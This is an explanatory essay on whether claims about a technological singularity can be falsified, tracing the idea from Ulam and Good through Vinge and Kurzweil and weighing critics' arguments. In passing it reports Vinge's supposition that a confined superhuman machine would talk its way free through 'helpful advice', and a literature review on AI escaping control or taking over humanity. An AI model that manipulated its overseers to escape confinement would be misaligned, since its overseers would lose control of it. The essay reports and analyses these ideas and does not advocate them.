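# Is the Technological Singularity an Unfalsifiable Idea?

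## What is a technological singularity, and why is it said to lie beyond prediction?

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which machines more intelligent than humans change the world so fast, or so deeply, that earlier ways of understanding it fail. The best-known version is the singularity hypothesis, the claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) able to improve itself will quickly become a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Writers differ over how long the transition to a world shaped by superintelligence would take. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a survey of the debate for policy makers, describes versions in which it takes a few hours and others in which it takes decades.

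Some advocates go further and claim that nobody living before the transition can foresee what comes after it. Critics reply that no observation could count against such a claim. Some history makes the dispute easier to follow, because the people who developed the idea disagreed about what could be foreseen, and one or two of them were inconsistent about it.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" first appears in this context in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote for his friend. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs, as the two men knew them, could not continue. He described this in one sentence, without mentioning superhuman machines or making clear whether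 the phrase was von Neumann's or his own.

In complex analysis, a branch of mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. On the next page Ulam used another term from the same field to describe von Neumann as a forecaster. He wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", which means extending a function beyond the region where it is first known. Ulam judged most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War amazingly correct, but the calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war did not come. The remark about a singularity therefore comes from a conversation with a man who forecast freely, and it describes a break in human affairs without claiming that what lies beyond it is unknowable.

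I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, introduced machines to the idea. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) proposed that people would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby for many times the expense, and then one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than ever before.

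Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He predicted overpopulation, because medicine would have eliminated disease, and unemployment, because the machines would have designed efficient robots. He thought the first American and Russian machines would probably decide to join into one, which might lead to world government. He declined to work out how the machines would communicate, writing that nobody needed to settle this because they would suggest the way themselves.

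Three years later Good gave the argument the form that later writers quote, which appears on organism.earth's page of quotations from him. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, and he expected it to "transform society in an unimaginable way".

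Good (1965) was more exact about what could be foreseen in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He expected his own theory of the brain to explain part of the first machine's behaviour, but ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This disclaimer covers only the engineering of machines from the second generation onward. The word "unimaginable" applies more broadly, to society as a whole, though Good had imagined a fair amount of that society in 1962.

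Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science-fiction writer, made the limits of prediction central to the idea of the Singularity. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first published piece on the subject. He wrote in the column that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The science-fiction dictionary entry *Singularity*, which quotes the column, also includes his complaint as a writer that this prospect made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible.

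Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave the idea its standard statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also gave a range of dates. He called the event "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and reported that writers of technically careful science fiction already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He could offer only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or a day after the event.

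In the same paper, Vinge nonetheless described what might follow the Singularity. He expected attempts to confine a superhuman machine to fail, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He expected extremely high-bandwidth networks, and minds whose parts can be copied, merged, enlarged or shrunk to fit the problem at hand. He also expected niches to remain for machines of roughly human ability, and he considered human extinction possible. He wrote that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about "strong superhumanity", his name for minds that differ from human ones in more than speed.

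The American inventor Ray Kurzweil hardly stresses our ignorance of what lies beyond the singularity. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) belongs to a tradition that reasons from growth curves. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of this debate, explain that forecasters in this tradition project the growth of such things as internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans, then infer what engineers will be able to build. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045 and describes at length the life that follows. In Eden's summary of this kind of scenario, people merge their biology with technology, become superintelligent themselves, and overcome disease, ageing and hunger.

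### Three schools

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) objected to the habit of conflating these positions and sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

The core claim of Kurzweil's accelerating change school is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes will underestimate it. The strong form of the claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

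Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim requires each improvement to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each fission does in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. If each improvement leads to 0.9 of another, the first leads to a total of ten, including itself (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10), and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the total keeps growing until the process reaches a physical limit.

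Vinge's event horizon school argues that humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for the last hundred thousand years, and that human brains produced all social and technological progress. Minds that surpass ours will therefore create a future that is different in kind and far weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because a lesser mind cannot tell what a greater one will do. Contributors to LessWrong define the event horizon thesis similarly, as the view that what follows superintelligence will be alien and unpredictable in a way that the results of other technologies were not.

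Unpredictability is central only to this last school. The strong form of accelerating change is nearly the opposite claim, that forecasting works. The intelligence explosion is a claim about how fast and how far intelligence will grow, and a person can accept it whatever they believe about how much an observer could foresee. Even the event horizon school asserts unpredictability only in its strong claim. Its core claim is that the future will be very strange, and people sometimes predict strange things correctly.

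Yudkowsky thought that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI in order to describe the year 2099. That forecaster contradicts the strong event horizon claim, by predicting at all. He also contradicts the strong explosion claim, under which progress would by then run at the speed of transistors and leave the old curve behind. For the charge of unfalsifiability this means that an objection to Vinge may not touch Kurzweil, who can be wrong in any number of checkable ways. (On one point of history Yudkowsky slipped. He credited Vinge with coining the word, but Ulam had printed it a quarter of a century before the *Omni* column.)

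Eden looked instead for what the careful versions share. He settled on three elements: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity (a turning point in human history). A person can accept some of these without the others. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts superintelligence and acceleration but rejects discontinuity because, on the scale of cosmic evolution, he sees no reason to rank the arrival of superintelligence above earlier gains in complexity.

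### The borrowed physics

The comparison with a black hole also involves discontinuity, but the word "singularity" causes confusion. Physicists use it for a place where a theory's equations break down. At the centre of a black hole, general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives infinite density and infinite curvature of space-time. Most physicists take those infinities as a sign that the theory has failed there.

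An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole within which no light or other signal can escape to an outside observer. For a non-rotating black hole of mass M, it lies at the Schwarzschild radius, r = 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, this radius is about three kilometres.

General relativity still works well at that radius. The curvature of space-time around the hole grows in proportion to M/r³, so it is finite at the horizon and infinite only at the centre, where r is zero. In the coordinates that physicists first used, one term of the equations does become infinite at the horizon. This is caused by the coordinates, as Science 2.0's *Singularity*, a blog abstract on the two senses of the word, also points out, and a better choice removes it. Longitude similarly has no value at the North Pole, although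 the ice there is ordinary. A traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon.

The metaphor combines a singularity, where a model breaks down, with a horizon, which blocks the view. Vinge's 1983 sentence contains both, since the knotted space-time at the centre is the singularity and "impenetrable" suits the horizon. He used both ideas again in 1993, when he wrote of models that "must be discarded" (a breakdown) and an "opaque wall" (a horizon). Eden derives the term from black holes and explains the discontinuity by the horizon around them. That derivation fits Vinge but fits Ulam poorly, because Ulam used the phrase as a mathematician and physicists adopted the name "black hole" only in the 1960s.

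The word "singularity" also has a mathematical meaning, a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Hyperbolic growth has a singularity because its curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth remains finite at every date, so a forecast of exponential growth has no singularity in this sense.

How much we can predict about the transition depends on which part of a black hole it resembles. If it is like the centre, present theories can't usefully describe it, and people who lived through it would need new ones. If it is like the horizon, the known laws hold on both sides. An outside observer gets no reports from within but can still work out a great deal about the interior from a theory that has passed its tests outside, and a traveller who crosses can check the result.

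The comparison with a horizon has another weakness. Nobody receives signals from any future event, including next week's weather, so the lack of a signal cannot distinguish the singularity from other future events. The argument that the singularity is beyond prediction therefore has to depend on the metaphor's other claim, that the models fail.

### Falsifiability, and three kinds of claim

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Suppose a man at a bus stop says that the last bus leaves at 11:40. His claim is falsifiable because seeing a bus leave at midnight would prove him wrong. If he says instead that a bus will come sooner or later, no amount of waiting can falsify his claim, because a bus could still come later. A falsifiable claim can be true, and it can be one that nobody is able to test today.

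Whether a singularity claim passes this test depends on the kind of claim. An arrival claim predicts that the transition will happen, or when. Good's prediction of 1978 was one, and it proved wrong. "A singularity will come some day" is another, and it resembles the second remark at the bus stop. Arrival claims can also come with signs to watch for. Vinge described what he would expect to see if no Singularity was on the way. Hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s, because designers could not automate the complex work needed to keep improving it. Some machines would be very powerful, but none would ever wake up.

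A content claim is about what the world or its machines will be like after the transition. Examples are Good's claim about overpopulation and Vinge's claim about minds that merge and divide. Such claims are usually conditional, so a person can hold that superintelligent machines would escape confinement and still doubt that anyone will ever build them. A missed date does not refute a content claim. Only people or machines that exist after the transition could check it directly.

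Until then, a content claim can be supported only by transfer, which means using evidence from before the transition to support beliefs about what follows it. Good, for example, expected the machines to act as one because he had compared them with human committees, whose members have to communicate through slow speech. Vinge reasoned from the rise of humankind and from the way people treat animals. The strong event horizon claim is essentially that transfer is impossible. Someone who accepts it can still make arrival claims, such as predicting a date.

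## How does the argument that singularity claims cannot be tested run?

Critics who say that nobody could test a claim about life after the singularity usually start from Vinge's own picture of discarded models and an opaque wall. In full, their argument has five premises:

1. "The singularity" means the point at which our models fail.
2. So no model that we hold tells us what follows it.
3. So nothing that people learn before it applies after it.
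4. So no observation available to us can count for or against a claim about what follows it.
5. Yet advocates make confident predictions about what follows it.

The argument combines points from the writers discussed below, none of whom gives all of it. The definition comes from advocates and their interpreters. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to the breakdown of a mathematical function, and Doctorow, in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, an interview with Kurzweil, writes of a "black hole in history". The claims that no model extends past the event and that no earlier lesson applies there amount to what Yudkowsky called the strong event horizon claim. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) come nearest to saying that no observation can count for or against the claim, though their subject is AI catastrophe. The complaint about confident predictions appears in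 *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (2025), where Leroux and Larivée accuse advocates of presenting their predictions as truths.

### From failed models to missing evidence

Defining a term does not show that any actual event fits the definition. Suppose a meteorologist defines a "blind storm" as one that no forecaster predicts. It follows that nobody will forecast a blind storm, but not that any particular storm will be a blind one. Likewise, if "singularity" means a failure of our models, machines could far surpass us without a singularity, as long as our models kept working. To draw a conclusion about superintelligence, a critic has to show separately that superintelligence would make our models fail.

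Whether singularity claims can be tested also depends on how our models fail. The function 1/x has no value when x is 0, whereas an old map of a rebuilt city still gives answers, many of them wrong. Only the first kind of failure leaves us with no account of what follows. If our models of wages or elections fail like the map, they still give predictions about life after the transition, and people who live through it can check them. Vinge's language suggests this second kind of failure, since people discard a model after it has given them wrong answers.

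The argument also depends on how many models fail. Ulam's remark was about human affairs, and every theory of human affairs could fail while arithmetic and the theory of heat still held. To conclude that no model implies anything about what follows the singularity, a critic has to take "our models" to mean all models and "fail" to mean that they imply nothing. The inference is then valid, but the definition describes something much stranger than the arrival of very clever machines.

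The argument's largest gap is between "no model tells us what follows" and "nothing we have learned applies". Suppose the bus company from the earlier example scraps its timetable from Monday. The man at the stop no longer has a model of when the buses will run, but he still knows that no bus can cross the town in ten seconds and that double-deckers cannot fit under the low bridge. He would know nothing about the buses only if everything he knew had been in the timetable. The singularity argument similarly has to assume that people can apply what they now know to the future only through the models that fail. Evidence, rather than a definition, is needed to settle whether any constraint like the low bridge would survive superintelligence.

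If nothing learned before the transition applies after it, no observation made before it can count for or against a claim about what comes after. This step is valid and close to a restatement, because evidence gathered now can bear on that later world only if what we learn from it still applies there. But the step depends on reading "available to us" as "available before the transition", so it doesn't show that such claims are unfalsifiable. People living after the transition could look for Vinge's merging and dividing minds and find none, which is enough to make his claim falsifiable.

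Even if nobody can test singularity claims now, a critic who says nobody ever could must also assume that no observers will remain, or that none will understand what they see. Human extinction would remove the human observers, but machines might keep records. If the transition took decades, people would also see much of it as it happened.

The premise that nothing learned before the singularity will apply after it also creates a problem for anyone who believes it, because it is itself a claim about what follows the singularity. If no observation can count for or against such claims, no observation supports this one. An advocate must then rest the premise on the definition of the singularity, which establishes nothing about the world, or on a general argument about what lesser minds can know of greater ones. A critic can avoid this problem by assuming the premise only to show what it implies.

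### The charge of self-contradiction

The complaint that advocates predict what they call unpredictable does not follow from the other premises. It describes what certain people do, and it supports the charge that a person's claims are inconsistent with one another, which is different from showing that any single claim is untestable.

Contradicting oneself and being unfalsifiable are nearly opposite faults. When two claims contradict each other, logic alone shows that at least one of them is false, so a person who asserts both can be refuted without any observation. A prediction definite enough to contradict "nothing can be foreseen" is also usually definite enough to be wrong. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil has repeatedly claimed that by 2029 an AI will do everything that any human being can do, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence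 a billionfold by merging with it. People will be able to check the second prediction in 2045.

It is also hard to find an advocate who both says that we cannot see past the singularity and predicts what lies beyond it. Kurzweil makes such predictions but hardly claims that the future is hidden from him, and a forecaster who gives only a date makes no claim about what follows. Vinge comes closest, since he wrote of an opaque wall and also expected a confined superhuman machine to talk its way out. But he presented much of this as analogy and best guess, so he contradicts himself only if "opaque" means that we can know nothing at all about what is behind the wall.

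Leroux and Larivée, of the Université de Montréal, see a different contradiction. They write that advocates count on Moore's law continuing but reject continuity when they predict a sudden break in history. Of these critics, they come closest to setting "before" against "after", but the two claims as stated are compatible. Water on a steady flame warms by about the same amount each minute until it boils, and then it rapidly turns to steam. A smooth trend in one thing, such as the number of transistors on a chip, can likewise cause an abrupt change in another, such as who runs the economy. Yudkowsky's forecaster, who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is a clearer case of inconsistency.

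### Ganascia, and the appeal to Popper

Leroux and Larivée take much of their material from the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who wrote *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017). He summarized his view in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an issue of the UNESCO Courier, where he distinguished two things that people call AI. One is a scientific discipline, which began in 1956 with the conjecture that every cognitive function could be described precisely enough to program a computer to reproduce it. In more than sixty years, he wrote, nothing had disproved this conjecture or irrefutably proved it. The other is the idea of an artificial being that competes with humans, which he said owed more to science fiction than to "any tangible scientific reality confirmed by experiments and empirical observations".

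This complaint is that nobody has confirmed the idea, which is different from saying that nobody could refute it. A claim can go unconfirmed for a long time because the means of checking it do not exist yet. *AI and the Singularity* (2019), a special issue that invited contributions from both advocates and sceptics, takes this milder position, concluding that the question could not be settled while AI was still in its infancy. On this view, later evidence may settle it.

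Ganascia himself treats dated claims as claims that can fail. In an interview, Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?* (2024), he said that Vinge had predicted the singularity for 2023 and that "clearly, it's not here yet". (He was a little hard on Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that the technological means would exist within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if the event came after 2030. Leroux and Larivée say that Vinge moved the date later on, but both statements are in the 1993 paper.)

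In the same interview, Ganascia made a claim of his own that would be much harder to refute. He said that machines may well come to reproduce each cognitive capacity better than people do, but would still not be more intelligent than us because they have no consciousness. Under this definition of intelligence, no machine's performance could count against his view that machines will not surpass us. Only a test for machine consciousness could, and he did not propose one, so a sceptic's position can also be out of reach of observation.

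Leroux and Larivée explicitly call the singularity unfalsifiable, citing Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by trying to refute its theories and that a theory nothing could refute is not scientific. They compare the idea to psychoanalysis, whose defenders, they say, count every new case as a confirmation because the theory fits whatever happens. Advocates of the singularity similarly offer a range of futures, including the transfer of consciousness, biotechnology and conscious robots, and Leroux and Larivée remark that if everything is true, then nothing is.

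The argument includes a sound logical point. An observation contradicts "A or B or C" only if it rules out all three, so a person who keeps adding alternatives takes less and less risk of being wrong. A racing tipster who names every horse cannot be wrong, but if a hundred tipsters name one horse each, most will be wrong and the race will show which. Leroux and Larivée gather their range of futures from many advocates and treat it as if it came from one evasive person. They also ask why, if the predictions are so precise, advocates disagree about the form of the singularity and the year of its arrival. Such disagreement means that most advocates are mistaken, which they could not be if their claims were compatible with everything.

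Their second authority is Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who described how scientists abandon a paradigm (a shared framework of assumptions and methods) when too many unsolved puzzles pile up. After the singularity, as Leroux and Larivée understand its advocates, autonomous machines would keep making discoveries forever and could solve every puzzle. Paradigms would therefore stop changing, and the idea of a singularity would remove one of the foundations of science. Advocates need not accept this argument, because Vinge's school denies that we can describe science after the singularity at all, and machines that solved every puzzle might go through many paradigms in the process. Leroux and Larivée also attribute a definite claim about the future to the advocates, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation that the doctrine is too vague to refute.

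In developing this argument, Leroux and Larivée assert that AI only processes what people already know and will always depend on humans to improve. This claim is bold and falsifiable, since a machine that improved itself without human help would contradict it. Such a machine would also support the singularity hypothesis. Their own reasoning therefore implies that observations can be evidence for or against the transition coming, whatever they think about what comes next.

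They also appeal to the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that scientists should seek knowledge for its own sake rather than for reward. They repeat Ganascia's suggestions that technology companies spread the idea for reasons such as publicity and political advantage. Such motives are a reason to be careful about taking a company's word, but they don't affect whether its claims can be tested. For example, a car salesman has every reason to exaggerate a car's fuel economy, but any buyer can check his figure on the road.

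### Can a meaningless claim be unfalsifiable?

A trilemma published in the journal Philosophy and Technology in 2023 challenges the beliefs that a technological singularity is likely to happen soon and that people ought to act so that it benefits humanity or at least does no harm. According to the argument, the concept of a singularity behind both beliefs has a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense at all. Taken literally, it describes a mathematical artefact that probably never occurs in nature. Taken metaphorically, it rests on data that fit a levelling curve as well as an accelerating one. If it has no sense, the two beliefs are meaningless, and anyone who takes that position must concede that they are unfalsifiable and, by Popper's standard, pseudoscientific. The proposed conclusion is that researchers should then drop the concept.

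The last part of this argument treats a sentence as both meaningless and unfalsifiable, but it cannot be both in the sense critics normally intend. They mean that a claim is compatible with every possible observation, and a meaningless sentence such as "The glimf will arrive soon" makes no claim. No observation would contradict that sentence, so it is unfalsifiable if the word simply means "not falsifiable", but so is anything else that makes no claim. Popper offered his criterion as a way to distinguish science from other things people say, and he allowed that many of those other things are meaningful.

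A critic who called the concept nonsense would also have to give up other objections to it. The denial of a meaningless sentence is equally meaningless, so he could no longer say that the singularity will not come, or even that it is improbable. He could not accuse advocates of contradicting themselves, since only meaningful claims can conflict. And he would have to drop the first premise of the argument about failed models, because that premise defines the concept.

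The argument that "singularity" is meaningless depends largely on the lack of a precise definition that everyone accepts. Many useful words lack one. Astronomers argued for years over what counts as a planet, yet they could still predict Jupiter's position accurately. People who use a disputed word can instead state what they mean by it. The claim "By 2045, machines will design better computers than any team of people can" does not contain the word "singularity", and it could turn out to be false. Under the trilemma, machines with superhuman intelligence might exist even if all talk of a singularity is nonsense. Its third option is therefore, at most, an objection to the word and does not affect forecasts like this one.

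### Futures that are only plausible or implausible

Bareis and colleagues state the untestability claim more carefully. They reviewed the academic literature on existential risk from AI, meaning the danger that an AI beyond human control destroys or takes over humanity. Many of the futures covered in the review begin with machines that surpass humans, though the review is not about the singularity itself.

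They searched the academic journal databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 for combinations of terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search returned 233 items, or 188 without duplicates, and they kept 110 after reading the abstracts. At least two of the three authors then read each article and recorded, on a common coding sheet, how it defined AI and risk, how it handled time and probability, and what social and material conditions it assumed. At this stage they dropped another 29 articles that did not meet their criteria, which left 81.

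They found a fragmented discussion with many bold and poorly supported claims. Writers often described AI in human terms and seldom considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They reviewed only original articles in English from the two databases, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the wider debate. This is a serious restriction for the dispute over the singularity, because Kurzweil made his case in a popular book and Vinge made his in a symposium paper and a magazine column.

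Before presenting these results, Bareis and colleagues explain their method and write that hypotheses about such futures "lack the crucial epistemological quality of verifiability or falsifiability". They think the uncertainty is so great that nobody can reduce the possible futures to a manageable number of scenarios, and that a reader can judge them only as more or less plausible. They assumed this before analysing the 81 articles, which do not provide evidence for it, so a critic who cites the review as having found that these claims are unfalsifiable has misread it.

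The assumption is also open to doubt, because having many possible outcomes makes forecasting hard but does not make forecasts untestable. Nobody can list all the ways next year's football season might go, but a prediction of the champion will still turn out right or wrong.

Bareis and colleagues' account of plausibility counts against the argument from failed models. They judge whether a future is plausible by comparing its assumptions with what is known about technology and society now, which requires some present knowledge to apply after the transition. If none did, every future beyond the transition would be equally plausible, and their review would have had no purpose. They hold that nobody can prove or disprove claims about such futures, but they firmly reject the idea that present knowledge has no bearing on them.

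Bareis and colleagues also point to a source of untestability unrelated to failed models. Some of the articles mark the great change by an inner state of the machine. Saavedra-Rivano, whom they quote, divides history at the moment when AI systems acquire self-consciousness. Bareis and colleagues contrast such markers with contests between machines and people, where anybody can see who won. If the transition begins when a machine becomes aware of itself, two observers with the same evidence might never agree on whether it has begun. Advocates can avoid this difficulty by defining the event through what machines do.

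Bareis and colleagues take up the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's complaint about how speculative claims gain their force, through what he called the "radical foreshortening of the conditional". A writer begins with "if", as in "if machines become superintelligent, they will escape our control", and discusses the escape at such length and with such urgency that readers forget the "if". The consequence then seems to demand action now, although nobody has argued that the condition will be met.

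Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of superintelligent machines arising this century is 10 per cent, and that the chance of their escaping control if they do arise is 90 per cent. The chance of both is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent, but a reader who forgets the "if" will think it is 90 per cent. An advocate can slip in this way from a conditional content claim into a confident prediction without deciding to make one. This probably explains more of the confidence that critics object to than outright self-contradiction does.

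Nordmann's complaint does not count against the conditional itself. Suppose a sign on a glass case reads "If you break this glass, an alarm will sound." Nobody can prove the sign wrong while the glass is whole, but the claim is still falsifiable, because someone could break the glass and hear nothing, and in the meantime an electrician can inspect the wiring. Content claims about superintelligence are conditionals of this kind, and the dispute is over whether anything can be examined now to check them, as the wiring can.

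### Belief in the singularity as faith

Many critics prefer to call the singularity a religion. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* calls it science fiction's "faith-based initiative", and Doctorow wrote that he could not tell whether it was a technical belief system or a spiritual one. *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers* (Ben-Ari, 2017), a blog post on Ganascia's book, reports that Ganascia compares the singularity with the monotheistic religions and their creed of a better world. *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (Cannon, 2011), however, argues that the singularity is compatible with religious views but is not itself a religion.

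Scholars have made the comparison on historical grounds. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci attributes the belief that computers will become transcendently intelligent, and that people will upload their minds into them, to the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Jewish and Christian culture. Geraci and Robinson add that the claims of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrow their structure from texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. This may well explain where the beliefs came from and why they are popular, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can test them. Even religious predictions of the apocalypse can be testable, since preachers have often named the day on which the world would end and been proved wrong when it passed.

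The Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) takes a friendlier view. It argues that to ask whether Kurzweil's idea is accurate is to misunderstand prophecy, and that the idea, like science fiction, is a true picture of what its admirers think about human beings. Read this way, as literature, the idea cannot be refuted. But Kurzweil attaches dates to his claims and does not seem to want them exempt from refutation.

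Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord make the comparison most exactly in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011). They consider "weighty-and-unseen" beliefs, which concern some momentous being or event that nobody has yet observed, and recognise only three standards for holding them. A rationalist asks for a deductive proof or argument, an empiricist asks for direct perception of the belief's object, and a fideist believes without evidence, or even against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* defines fideism as the view that faith is in some sense independent of reason, if not hostile to it. The Bringsjords apply these standards to the claim that the singularity will arrive within, perhaps, a century. They reject the abstract arguments for it and say that what we can perceive counts against it, because a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to hold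 a conversation. They conclude that believers must be fideists.

The three standards leave out most of what people ordinarily call evidence. Nobody can perceive next year's eclipse today, or deduce it without observations of the Moon. Astronomers predict it by applying well-tested regularities to past observations, and the Bringsjords' definition of empiricism excludes that method. By their standards, nearly every belief about an important future event would be an act of faith, including the belief that the singularity will not come.

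Their example of the toddler also shows that they are not making the charge of unfalsifiability at all. They say that an observation counts against the singularity. If so, the opposite observation would have to count in its favour, by a simple rule of probability. Let S be the claim that the singularity will arrive within a century, and T the claim that toddlers will still be better at conversation than machines some years from now. The probability of S today is a weighted average of what it would be in the two cases:

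P(S) = P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not T) × P(not T)

If finding T true would lower the probability of S, finding T false must raise it. Suppose P(S) is 0.3, P(T) is 0.5 and P(S | T) is 0.1. Then P(S | not T) must be 0.5, since 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The observation has reversed since 2011. By 2024 even Ganascia, in the interview with Visionary Marketing, described machines that answer questions in well-formed prose, though he added that their answers were not always relevant and that they still failed at logic puzzles. A machine that talks well is a long way from a singularity, and how much this evidence matters depends on how closely one thinks the two are connected. But the Bringsjords chose the test themselves, and anyone who accepted it in 2011 ought to think the singularity somewhat more likely now.

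In a reply to them, Vinge agreed that pure rationalism is useless for discussing the singularity, and added that it is not much use outside mathematics anyway. He said scientists should combine reasoning with experiments that eliminate as many possibilities as they can, but people who discuss future technology can seldom do that. Instead, they have to consider several scenarios and watch for the symptoms and benchmarks that would distinguish them. He offered one such benchmark, which he called "weak superhumanity". If a program passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, its owners could run it on much faster hardware, and it would then think like a human being at many times the speed. Vinge regarded this goal as at least as specific as the Turing test.

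## Is falsifiability the right standard for such a claim?

Vinge wanted symptoms and benchmarks that would favour one scenario over another. Popper's standard is stricter because it requires a possible observation that would contradict the claim. Some claims about the singularity meet this standard and others don't, sometimes because their wording differs by a word or two.

### Three sentences and their denials

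Waiting can confirm the claim that a singularity will happen some day but can never refute it, because it sets no deadline. If the claim is instead that a singularity will happen by 2045, we will know whether it was true by the end of that year.

"Nothing after the singularity can be predicted" is a claim about every prediction, so one successful prediction would refute it. That prediction would have to be specific, because trivial ones like "two and two will still make four" don't count. Its author would also need to have had reasons that explain why it came true, because if a thousand people guess at random, a few will be right.

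The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a prediction that could test the claim of unpredictability. In a comment on Vinge's work, quoted in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he said he was not at all sure that unpredictability would hold. He expected a superintelligence to start a spherical wave of colonization through space, moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If observers after the transition saw such a wave, it would be hard to argue that nobody could have predicted anything. Otherwise, the claim would survive until some other prediction succeeded.

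The claim that a singularity will never happen has the opposite defect from the claim that one will happen some day. A singularity would refute it, but no number of centuries without one could confirm it, because one might still happen later. Popper's followers illustrate the same asymmetry with the claim that all swans are white, which one black swan refutes but no number of white swans can prove.

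Popper accepted that a bare claim of existence, with no limit of time or place, falls outside science. His criterion therefore counts the sceptic's "never" as scientific and the advocate's "some day" as unscientific, although one of the two must be true. That is no reason to believe the sceptic. The difference also disappears once the two sides agree on a deadline, since "by 2045" and "not by 2045" stand or fall on the same day. (Popper argued separately that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, and *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the singularity on the border between what he called "technological prediction" and what he condemned as "prophecy".)

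Even the claim that a singularity will never happen is harder to refute than the swan example suggests. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) explains that Popper required a second hypothesis that contradicts the first and that different people can test for themselves, such as "there are black swans in Western Australia". A single contradicting observation was not enough. To refute "never", observers would have to agree that they were seeing a singularity, and people who define the word differently might not.

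### Häggström on the burden of proof

In a blog post, Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology, calls people who abuse this asymmetry "vulgopopperians". He describes a vulgopopperian as someone who knows a moderate amount of Popper and likes the swan example. Whenever two hypotheses compete, the vulgopopperian finds some asymmetry that puts nearly the whole burden of proof on the one he dislikes. He takes the other for granted until somebody conclusively proves the one he dislikes.

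Häggström had in mind two local colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, who had attacked his book and Bostrom's at a seminar. All three agreed that superintelligence is possible in principle. They disagreed about two hypotheses, which Häggström formulated as follows:

- H1: superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not be able to reach it by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
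- H2: superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology will be able to reach it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

By Häggström's account, Lappin and Dubhashi treated H1 like "all swans are white", a claim they could assume was correct until someone refuted it by building a superintelligence. They dismissed the evidence for H2 as showing a "mere logical possibility". When Häggström cited Kurzweil's proposal to scan a human brain and copy its structure to faster hardware, they treated mentioning a potential complication as enough to reject the whole proposal.

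Häggström then imagined a vulgopopperian who favors H2 instead. This person argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a definite obstacle, such as a theorem showing that only a blind search through an astronomical number of designs could find one. Until somebody finds that obstacle, H2 stands, and arguments for H1 show only that it is logically possible. Häggström endorses neither position. He thinks that neither hypothesis is obviously more plausible at the outset and that both should carry the same burden of proof.

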